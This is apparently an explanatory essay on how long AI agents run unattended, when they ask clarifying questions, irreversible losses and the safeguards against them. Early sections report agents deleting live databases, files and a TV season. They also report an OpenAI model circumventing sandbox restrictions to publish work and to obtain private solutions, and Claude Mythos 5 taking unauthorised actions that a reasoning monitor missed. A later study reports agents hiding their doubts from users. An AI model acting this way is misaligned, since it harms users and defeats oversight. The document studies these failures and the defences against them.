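Some of the worst recent accidents took almost no time. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database and latest backups of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It then deleted a storage area through a connection that, the company's founder said, was unrelated to the job but had permission to delete.

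*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes 30 hours of disruption. The newest backup the founder could find was three months old, so the rental companies lost three months of reservations. The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data.

In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A month later, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of the television competition *The Challenge*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the backup failed and the editors had to cut the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor", not AI.

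Limiting agents to ten-minute runs would not have made a firm any safer from the first two accidents. The important protections were narrower access and working backups. Having the agent ask a question would also have helped, but only right before the deletion, which could come at any point in a run.

Many of the tools that agents can use take such actions. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from those that change nothing (333 tools) to those whose effects nobody can reverse (115). These labels are drafts. When 148 of them were checked against new ratings, most of which were AI suggestions that Sufi approved, only 75 matched, and 67 of the new ratings were stricter. The count covers the tools available to agents, not how often agents use them.

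Waghmare and Sufi say exact recovery is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, someone has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup can provide the record, but exact recovery is no longer possible once a customer has read an email the agent sent.

More capable agents probably increase these losses indirectly, because people trust them with more access. A firm might let a weak agent edit a copy of its customer database, then let a stronger one change the live version. The stronger agent could make fewer mistakes per hour and still have a larger expected loss.

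### OpenAI's persistent model

More capable models can also get around the restrictions meant to keep losses small. In July 2026, OpenAI described this problem in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Unlike earlier models, it often kept trying when its sandbox blocked it, and it sometimes got past the restrictions.

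In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

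OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight because the information was a useful training method, but if it had been a customer's private data, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems and worked around a security check that had blocked its first attempt. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, and that a monitor also had to consider the goal of the whole sequence.

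The company paused access to the model while it worked on the problem. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so an agent given a clear request may still become more likely to go off track as it continues. Training the model to remember its instructions made it follow them for longer.

OpenAI also built tests from the incidents, let users see more of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows the entire run. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

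OpenAI did not publish rates, and the replays used situations it already knew about, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of failure. But the incidents are good evidence that a permission setting may contain one model and not its successor. They also give less reason to expect that an agent will ask when it lacks permission, because the model encountered a clear reason to stop and treated it as another problem to solve.

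### Asking for help when some mistakes are permanent

If every mistake can be corrected, an agent can learn by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-action example to show why this fails when some mistakes are permanent. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from what it has seen. No learning method can guarantee a good result unless the agent gets help or has some other information.

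In their model, the agent can ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do. The researchers measure the agent's regret, which is the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting point minus the agent's. They want both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and its regret per step to approach zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows.

The method records the situations in which the mentor has answered. At each step the agent picks a provisional action, then looks for the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action. It also occasionally asks at random, to improve its provisional choices.

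Plaut and colleagues proved that this method achieves both aims, even though some mistakes are permanent and the agent may never see the same situation twice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gave an earlier guarantee for an agent that sometimes hands a decision to an adviser, but only for a finite number of situations.

The newer result rests on strong assumptions:

- The mentor can answer at every step, before the agent acts. The guarantee is that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, who may not be perfect.
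- An action that the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.
- The agent can measure similarity perfectly, so it always recognises an unfamiliar situation.
- The agent sees everything relevant about its situation. It also knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and that set is simple enough to learn from.

The last assumption matters because, without a learnable set of policies, an agent must in the worst case either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

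Even when the assumptions hold, questions may become rare very slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as

*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2))

Leaving out the constants in the formula gives these values:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |
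| 100 | 96% | 93% |

These are worst-case limits, not forecasts, and the rate of decline matters more than the percentages. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many steps with one number and about four million times as many with ten. The researchers say the method is not ready for practical use, but they expect that giving the agent examples to start with would help considerably.

Current agents are also far from recognising unfamiliar situations perfectly. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It found that the models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. When separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, saw the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during its run the model clearly recognised this in only about 1% of its actions.

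The theory only partly supports the argument for reversal. A good agent asks often in new surroundings, where a careless one would carry on, so its runs are shorter there. As the surroundings become familiar, the good agent asks less and its runs get longer. A firm that has used the same agent on similar work for a year should therefore hope to see longer runs. A short run is a better sign on unfamiliar work, if the agent can tell that the work is unfamiliar.

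### Limiting the loss without a question

People can also use safeguards to reduce the loss itself. Under the rule for asking, the agent should guess if the loss from a wrong guess is less than the cost of a question divided by the chance of error. If a question costs $4 and the chance of error is 10%, that limit is $40. An hour off track costs $50 in the earlier example, so a safeguard would have to catch the mistake within about 48 minutes for guessing to be the better choice.

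A spending limit caps how much computing a run can waste. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends that an agent hand over to a person when its chance of success falls below a threshold, the next action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget. An agent can apply the last two conditions even if it has no doubts about its own work. A budget can therefore replace a clarifying question, but it doesn't make the run any longer, because the handover still ends it.

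Sandboxes and version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files) protect against much of what can go wrong in programming. An agent that works on an isolated copy can do little harm beyond wasting money and a reviewer's time. Isolation is less useful when the job requires outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions.

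Some safeguards make it possible to cancel or reverse an agent's mistakes. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay gives users time to cancel a mistaken deletion without requiring their attention for correct ones. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system with a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of completed actions so that it can reverse them.

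Reversal is still uncommon, though. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that undoing the consequences of a bad record was the rarest capability it examined. Undoing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, was even rarer.

An undo option also only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents acted more often when an action could be undone, and often did not tell the user about their doubts. A 48-hour delay helps little if the agent reports success and the owner discovers the mistake on the third day.

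Automatic monitors can detect problems that the agent does not report, but they also miss some problems and interrupt good runs. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the agent's mistakes. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning made the surroundings seem simulated. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary pauses.

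Waghmare and Sufi measured a similar burden by applying an approval rule to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The rule requires approval before actions that are hard to reverse, and before sending anything out once the agent has read data. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. But in 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about once every five actions, and the simpler rule would have done so almost exactly as often. A firm that relied on either rule would face frequent interruptions even if its agents never asked a clarifying question.

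Safeguards such as backups and spending limits also don't prevent losses that have little to do with money. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally and An, 2026), a small sample of 20 university students used a general-purpose agent for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom on advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. When the agent acted without showing them a preview, they regretted handing over the task even if they rated the result a success. A backup or a spending limit would not have let these students confirm the action first.

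## Experiments on what a clarifying question is worth, and when

A short run can be a good sign only if stopping to ask improves the result and agents ask about the right things. To test this, researchers take tasks that agents can already do, hide part of the instructions, and see whether agents do better when they can ask for the missing part. The first experiments used models from late 2025. Later ones, which include models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, change some of the conclusions.

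### Hiding part of the instructions

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, released the LHAW benchmark in February 2026. They started from three existing sets of tasks. In TheAgentCompany, agents do office work at a simulated software firm, in SWE-Bench Pro they repair real programs, and in MCP-Atlas they use tools such as databases and search services. The researchers kept tasks that agents could complete or, for the office work, get at least halfway through, so that later failures would reflect missing information and not a lack of ability.

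A language model next picked out pieces of each instruction that could be removed, and sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind | What the agent no longer knows | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary", but of what, and for whom? |
| Constraint | The rules or limits | "List top customers", but by revenue or by number of orders? |
| Input | Where the material is | "Use the latest dataset", but which one? |
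| Context | The background | "Send the report to the team", but which team? |

It is hard to tell from an instruction's wording alone how much a gap in it matters. In one office task, the original instruction was to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then save them in a spreadsheet. The altered version named the same files and left out the calculation but still specified a column headed "Total Earnings", so an agent could probably work out what to do.

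Pu and colleagues therefore sorted the altered tasks by how agents did on them in trials. The finished benchmark has 285 tasks. Every attempt failed on the 121 critical tasks, results were mixed on the 94 divergent tasks, and agents reliably inferred what was missing on the 70 benign tasks.

For the runs with questions, the researchers gave the agent a tool for messaging a simulated user, another language model that had the complete instructions and a list of the missing details. The simulated user supplied a missing detail if the agent asked for it and gave no other help. The researchers also warned the agent in its instructions that the task might lack critical information. People seldom give such a warning, so these agents probably asked more often than they would in ordinary use.

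### How much asking recovered

With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every MCP-Atlas task in at least one of three attempts. With one piece of information removed, it solved 60.5%, and being able to ask clarifying questions added 13.2 points. With two pieces removed, it solved 38.7%, and asking added 41.9 points. Its final score was higher with two pieces missing (about 81%) than with one (74%). The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but agents may notice larger gaps in their instructions more easily.

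The overall results varied with the model and the kind of work:

| Model and tasks | Runs with a question | Solved without questions | Solved with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, MCP-Atlas | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MCP-Atlas | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 69% | 91% |
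| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SWE-Bench Pro | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Sonnet 4.5 often asked clarifying questions when using tools but rarely when repairing code, where it gained nothing from being able to ask. On the office tasks, asking added only four to seven points to each model's score. Those tasks were difficult even with complete instructions, so the missing detail was often not the only obstacle.

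Most of the gain from asking came from the critical gaps. On MCP-Atlas, asking raised Opus 4.5 from 14% to 70% on critical tasks, but only from 73% to 77% on divergent ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% on benign tasks, a difference of only two tasks out of 20. This fits the rule for asking, since a question is worth little when the agent would probably have guessed correctly.

### The return on each question

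Pu and colleagues also calculated the points gained per question. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs and gained 32 points, or 0.17 per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained 0.07 per question.

A high return per question does not necessarily make an agent useful. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest return per question, 0.24, on the office tasks, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less than five points overall. An agent can score well on this measure by asking only when the gap is obvious and guessing the rest of the time.

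What an agent believes about the user also affects how many questions it asks and how much it gains from them. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Those 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, while the additional 142 in the first condition added about 0.06 each. So the agent dropped its less valuable questions first, but it also lost about a third of the benefit.

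Changing a short note in the instructions halved the number of questions the same model asked on the same tasks. Anyone comparing two agents by run length would need to know what each had been told about the user's time.

### Supplying the answer at different times

Gulati and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, varied when the missing information arrived in 84 of the LHAW tasks. They first ran each agent with complete instructions to see how many actions it normally needed. Then they withheld the information and supplied it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask for the information. The study, published in May 2026, covered four models and more than 6,000 runs.

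The table gives the pass@3 scores:

| Missing information and tasks | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
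| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone at 30%, and none was left by 70%.

Gulati and colleagues explain this with their commitment bound, which limits an answer's value by the share *C* of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. In one of their examples, the user wants data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", meaning CSV, a simple table format. Without that detail, the agents produced JSON, a format meant for programs. Suppose the export takes ten actions, and four of the first five are devoted to producing JSON. Then *C* is 80% at the halfway point, and the answer can be worth at most 20% of what it was worth at the start. Knowing the goal from the start raised pass@3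 by 0.40 on average, so the most it could add halfway through would be

0.40 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.08

The researchers measured an average gain of 0.04 at that point, which is within the limit. In the actual example, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions when they learned the format halfway through. When they learned it at 90%, all three had already finished the job in the wrong format.

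The researchers say that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a run, partly because an agent can find some of it by looking around. Their figures support this only weakly. At 30% and 50% of the way through, the gain on MCP-Atlas was 0.03, or about one more success across 28 task-model pairs. The gain was not statistically significant at any point in the run.

The steep fall for goals is also limited to MCP-Atlas, where it is based on 18 pairings. The number solved fell from 14 when the goal arrived 10% of the way through the run to nine at 30% and seven at 70%. The runs were only six to 20 actions long, so the 10% point usually came after the first action. This is weak evidence that an agent on an eight-hour job has 48 minutes to ask about the goal. The deadline may depend on how soon the agent makes its first big decision, which could come within minutes on a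 job of any length.

On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through still added 0.25, about two thirds of what it would have added at the start. Part of the reason may be that some of these tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same point. Code is also easy to change, so even a late answer can be worth having. The results are noisy, since several are better than those with complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference.

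Later answers wasted more work in every setting tested. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of that exploration may have been useful, so the true waste is probably lower.

### When the models chose the moment

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany:

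| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never asked | Not given |

The sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information had made no clear difference, so it is unclear whether asking halfway through was too late. On MCP-Atlas, it would have been far too late for questions about goals. The low success rates also make it hard to say what better timing would have achieved.

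How often a model asks can vary with the test setup. Pu and colleagues gave the same three models the same warning about missing information, also on tasks from TheAgentCompany, and the models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. The model that asked in 32% of runs never asked in the other team's test, apparently because the two teams used different selections of tasks and different software around the model.

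All three models are now about a year old, so these sessions are weak evidence of when current agents ask clarifying questions. Freelance work provides better evidence on timing with newer models.

### Asking before building

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000, into tests. The agent receives an incomplete request, looks through the supplied files and questions a simulated client until it chooses to start building. It must then build the software without further contact. It passes a job only if the program meets every requirement tested.

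For two inexpensive models, the researchers also tried giving no answers at all, giving the complete requirements, and letting the agent alternate between questions and coding:

| Model | No questions | Questions while building | Questions before building | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking made a much larger difference here than in most of the LHAW results, perhaps because a freelance request leaves out so much. Asking before starting was also far better than asking during the work. An agent that was free to ask during the work could have asked everything at the start, so the extra freedom seems to have hurt results. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept changing the agent's earlier decisions, and that it then confused old assumptions with current requirements. They did not run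 this comparison on the strongest models, which may be better at keeping track of such changes.

Conversations between the real clients and freelancers followed a similar pattern. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The timestamps don't show when the freelancer started building, but most of the important gaps evidently came up early.

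Even the newest models stopped asking too soon. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each got the client to fully explain between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements on average. The agents could ask as many questions as they wanted, and they could use the files to work out some of what they missed. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the jobs. On a job worth thousands of dollars, a few more questions would easily be worth the client's time if they turned a failed delivery into a successful one.

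Even after getting an answer, agents sometimes misunderstood the requirements. When Li and colleagues tested the agents' understanding separately, the agents got 3 to 6% of the questions about fully explained requirements wrong.

### Penalising both silence and pestering

An agent could do well on many tests of clarification by asking about everything. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Specialists inserted three to five "blockers" into each of 300 programming and database query tasks. A blocker might be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. One database question, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The answer to each blocker exists only in a hidden list, and an agent can pass a task only if it gets all of them right. Without asking questions, the models used to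 check the tasks passed no more than 5% of them.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. A question that hits a blocker gets the answer, and any other question gets the reply "irrelevant question". The researchers then calculate two shares. Precision is the share of questions that hit a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. They combine the two as

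Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that found the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

The first results, in April, were poor. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had complete information but 39% when it had to ask for it. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.4 missed about three quarters of the blockers in both sets of tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a task was impossible as stated and then submitted an answer anyway, so an agent may notice a gap without acting on it.

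Models have improved a great deal since then. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. The page doesn't label the score used for the ranking, but it appears to be pass@3. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% there, well above its 24% in the original study, so the newer scores are best compared with one another, not with the April figures.

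The answers are almost impossible to guess, so most of this improvement must come from agents asking better questions and using the answers. This is good evidence that agents can tell which of their guesses are doubtful, which is one condition of the argument for reversal. However, scores did not rise steadily with each release. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, slightly below Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5. These differences are within or close to the margins of error, but they give no sign that the skill improves automatically. The pass rate also doesn't measure how many needless questions the leading agents asked.

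Missing information still seems to cause failures that weak coding ability would not explain. Scale Labs lists scores of 99% for the leading models on the current version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions are complete. HiL-Bench takes its programming tasks from an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro, and half of its tasks are database work, so scores on the two benchmarks are only roughly comparable.

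Ask-F1 weights all blockers equally and all needless questions equally. It also allows a question to resolve only one blocker, so an agent that put four questions in one message would get credit for just one of them, even though a real colleague might prefer that message to four separate interruptions. To do well on HiL-Bench, an agent must therefore ask at least once for every blocker, which interrupts its run more often than a real user might want.

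### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, small compared with the leading ones, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, adding 0.3 to the reward for each question that addressed a blocker and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of all blockers it had found. After training, it solved more unseen tasks and asked better questions about them. Training only on database queries also improved performance on programming, and training only on programming improved performance on database queries, so the models had probably learned something general about when they lacked information.

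These rewards put a price on a question. On a task with four blockers, finding one is worth 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end. If *p* is the chance that a question hits a new blocker, asking pays on average when

0.55 × *p* > 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true if *p* is above about 15%. Doubling the penalty for a bad question would raise the threshold to about 27%, and the trained agent would presumably ask less and run for longer, without necessarily being better or worse at its work. How often an agent asks therefore depends partly on how heavily its developers chose to penalize interruptions.

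Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a model a quarter of that size, named CLARITI, to write questions that a separate coding agent's user would answer before work began. It was rewarded for questions that users could answer, that concerned important information, and that were neither repetitive nor generic. The coding agent then attempted 250 incomplete problem reports:

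| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the full report supplied | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so the more useful result is that it did as well with 41% fewer questions. It asked more often about the error the user had seen, which was the kind of information most closely linked to success. When the researchers removed the reward for questions that users could answer, success dropped to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. An agent may correctly identify what it needs to know and still ask someone who can't answer. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked no questions.

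Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, unchanging model assigns to the correct answer:

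information gain = ln *P*(answer with the reply) − ln *P*(answer without it)

A reply that raises the probability from 10% to 60% gives a gain of about 1.8, while one that raises it from 10% to 11% gives about 0.1. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which discourages the model from asking about clear requests. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes another training method that uses the same quantity.

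Agents can ask somewhat better questions without training. *CONTRA* (2026) has a coding agent generate many possible questions and keep only those whose answers would change what the program does. Other questions have no value, however uncertain the agent is about the answers. With a limit of five questions, all four coding agents tested chose better ones using this method than using three alternatives.

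### Early questions and the long run that follows

One early question barely shortens an agent's longest run, but a long job may need several answers. Suppose a job takes eight hours and needs four answers from the user, which is close to the average number of blockers in HiL-Bench. The lengths of the unattended runs then depend heavily on how the agent asks:

| How the agent asks | Average run | Longest run |
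|---|---|---|
| It never asks | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| All four questions in one message after ten minutes | 4 hours | 7 hours 50 minutes |
| One at a time, all within the first 48 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | At least 7 hours 12 minutes |
| One at a time, at random moments | 1 hour 36 minutes | About 3 hours 40 minutes |

Asking four questions early barely shortens an agent's longest unattended run, but asking them at random moments cuts it by more than half. The average run falls to half its length if the agent asks all four questions in one message, and to a fifth if it sends them in four separate messages.

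HiL-Bench gives a reason to doubt that agents can ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the description of a database task but not the database itself, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent can notice many gaps only by looking at the database, where it might find, for instance, that seven columns could each be the "overall" rating.

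But an agent can look around before it starts building. The agents in the freelance tests could read all the supplied files before they asked anything, and they did better when they finished asking before they wrote code. An agent that reads for its first 20 minutes and then sends its questions could catch many of the gaps that HiL-Bench hides in files and databases, and still have most of the day for uninterrupted work.

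Some questions will still come late, because neither the agent nor the user can foresee them. In the Upwork conversations, nearly a third of the later requirements came out after the first quarter. If one such question comes at a random moment in an eight-hour job, the longest uninterrupted stretch falls to six hours on average. On work like that, the agent with the longest run may well be the one that failed to ask a necessary question.

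## What usage records show about run length, questions and waiting

In most experiments on clarifying questions, simulated users answered at once, whereas real users may be in a meeting, asleep or busy with several other agents. Usage records give some idea of how long agents run in ordinary work, what ends their runs and how long they wait for a person afterward. The largest study of such records is Anthropic's from February 2026, which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models.

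### How long ordinary runs last

The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's records lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over a few months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Anthropic expected this because the product was attracting many new users, who are less likely to give an agent full freedom.

Only the longest turns changed much. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Someone who sends an agent 50 requests a day would see a turn that long about once every 20 working days.

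Run length rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic doubted that better models were the only cause. It suggested that heavy users were learning to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks, while the product also improved. It concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That would support the case for longer runs, but the rise doesn't show that the extra minutes were useful.

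The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic pointed out that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people back from their holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work. The new users alone could have had a large effect, because if they had as many turns as the existing users but no very long ones, the new 99.9th percentile would equal the old 99.8th. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, noted that the figure rebounded when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The dip is therefore poor evidence that agents had started to stop and ask at better moments.

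### Newer and independent figures

Anthropic's figures predate Claude Code's goal command and all of the company's current models. Newer records cover fewer people. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code activity logs from spring 2026 with data on companies' code changes. Roux's *Claude Dependency* gives one anonymous developer's statistics for September, 1,443 requests and 108 hours of agent work. In November, rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* described a single request that ran for 23 hours.

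| Records | Typical turn | Long turns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to January 2026 | Median 45 seconds | 1 in 1,000 over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | Median 1 minute | 1 in 1,000 over 94 minutes |
| Roux, one developer, September 2026 | Mean 4.5 minutes | Longest 5 hours 17 minutes |
| rulestack, one team, November 2026 | Not given | One of 23 hours |

The two medians are closer than they seem, because Jellyfish's formula adds a minute to every turn and so can't give a result below one minute. The long turns are harder to compare, because Jellyfish includes idle gaps in a turn's length and its data come from companies, while Anthropic's include hobbyists.

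The single developer's longest run was about 70 times the average, so it is a poor guide to that developer's ordinary day. The 23-hour turn also combined the work of many agents, including 22 long-lived helpers that used about two thirds of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

Jellyfish concludes that new models lengthen the longest runs, but its chart only weakly supports this. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of run length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes while people were first trying the model, and settled near 90 by late April, within the older model's range.

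Jellyfish also calls long-running agents more productive, but by its figures the longest turns produced fewer commits (saved sets of code changes) per minute than short ones. Turns in the longest 0.1% averaged 0.404 commits, about 20 times as many as turns in the shortest 90%, but they were more than 20 times as long. They lasted at least 94 minutes, while the shortest 90% can't have averaged much more than four, because half of all turns took a minute or less and 95% took no more than eight.

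The long turns needed much less human input, about two and a half requests per commit compared with 50 for the short ones. That favours long runs if people's attention is the scarce resource. But the jobs weren't similar, since many short turns probably answered a question about the code and had no reason to change it. A commit also doesn't show that the agent built what the user wanted.

Some of the longest runs involved little work. In a small sample, Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated builds and tests. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. These examples support the view that run time is a poor measure of how much work an agent does.

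Outsiders can't check Anthropic's or Jellyfish's data, but the SyFI Trace Atlas, from the University of Washington, publishes 357,161 steps from Claude and Codex sessions. It also publishes code that times each request from the user's message to the agent's last response, including time spent waiting for tools but not the wait for the next human message.

### What ends a run

For its February study, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by cause. The most common reasons were:

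| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Why the person interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could now carry on alone | 7% |
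| To ask for a password or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next part, such as testing, by hand | 7% |
| To get permission for an action | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Nearly half of the agent's stops (the 35% and the 13%) were about what the user wanted. Another 44% were for test results, access or approval, and firms could avoid many of those by giving agents better tools or wider permissions. Runs would then get longer without any improvement in the model's judgment.

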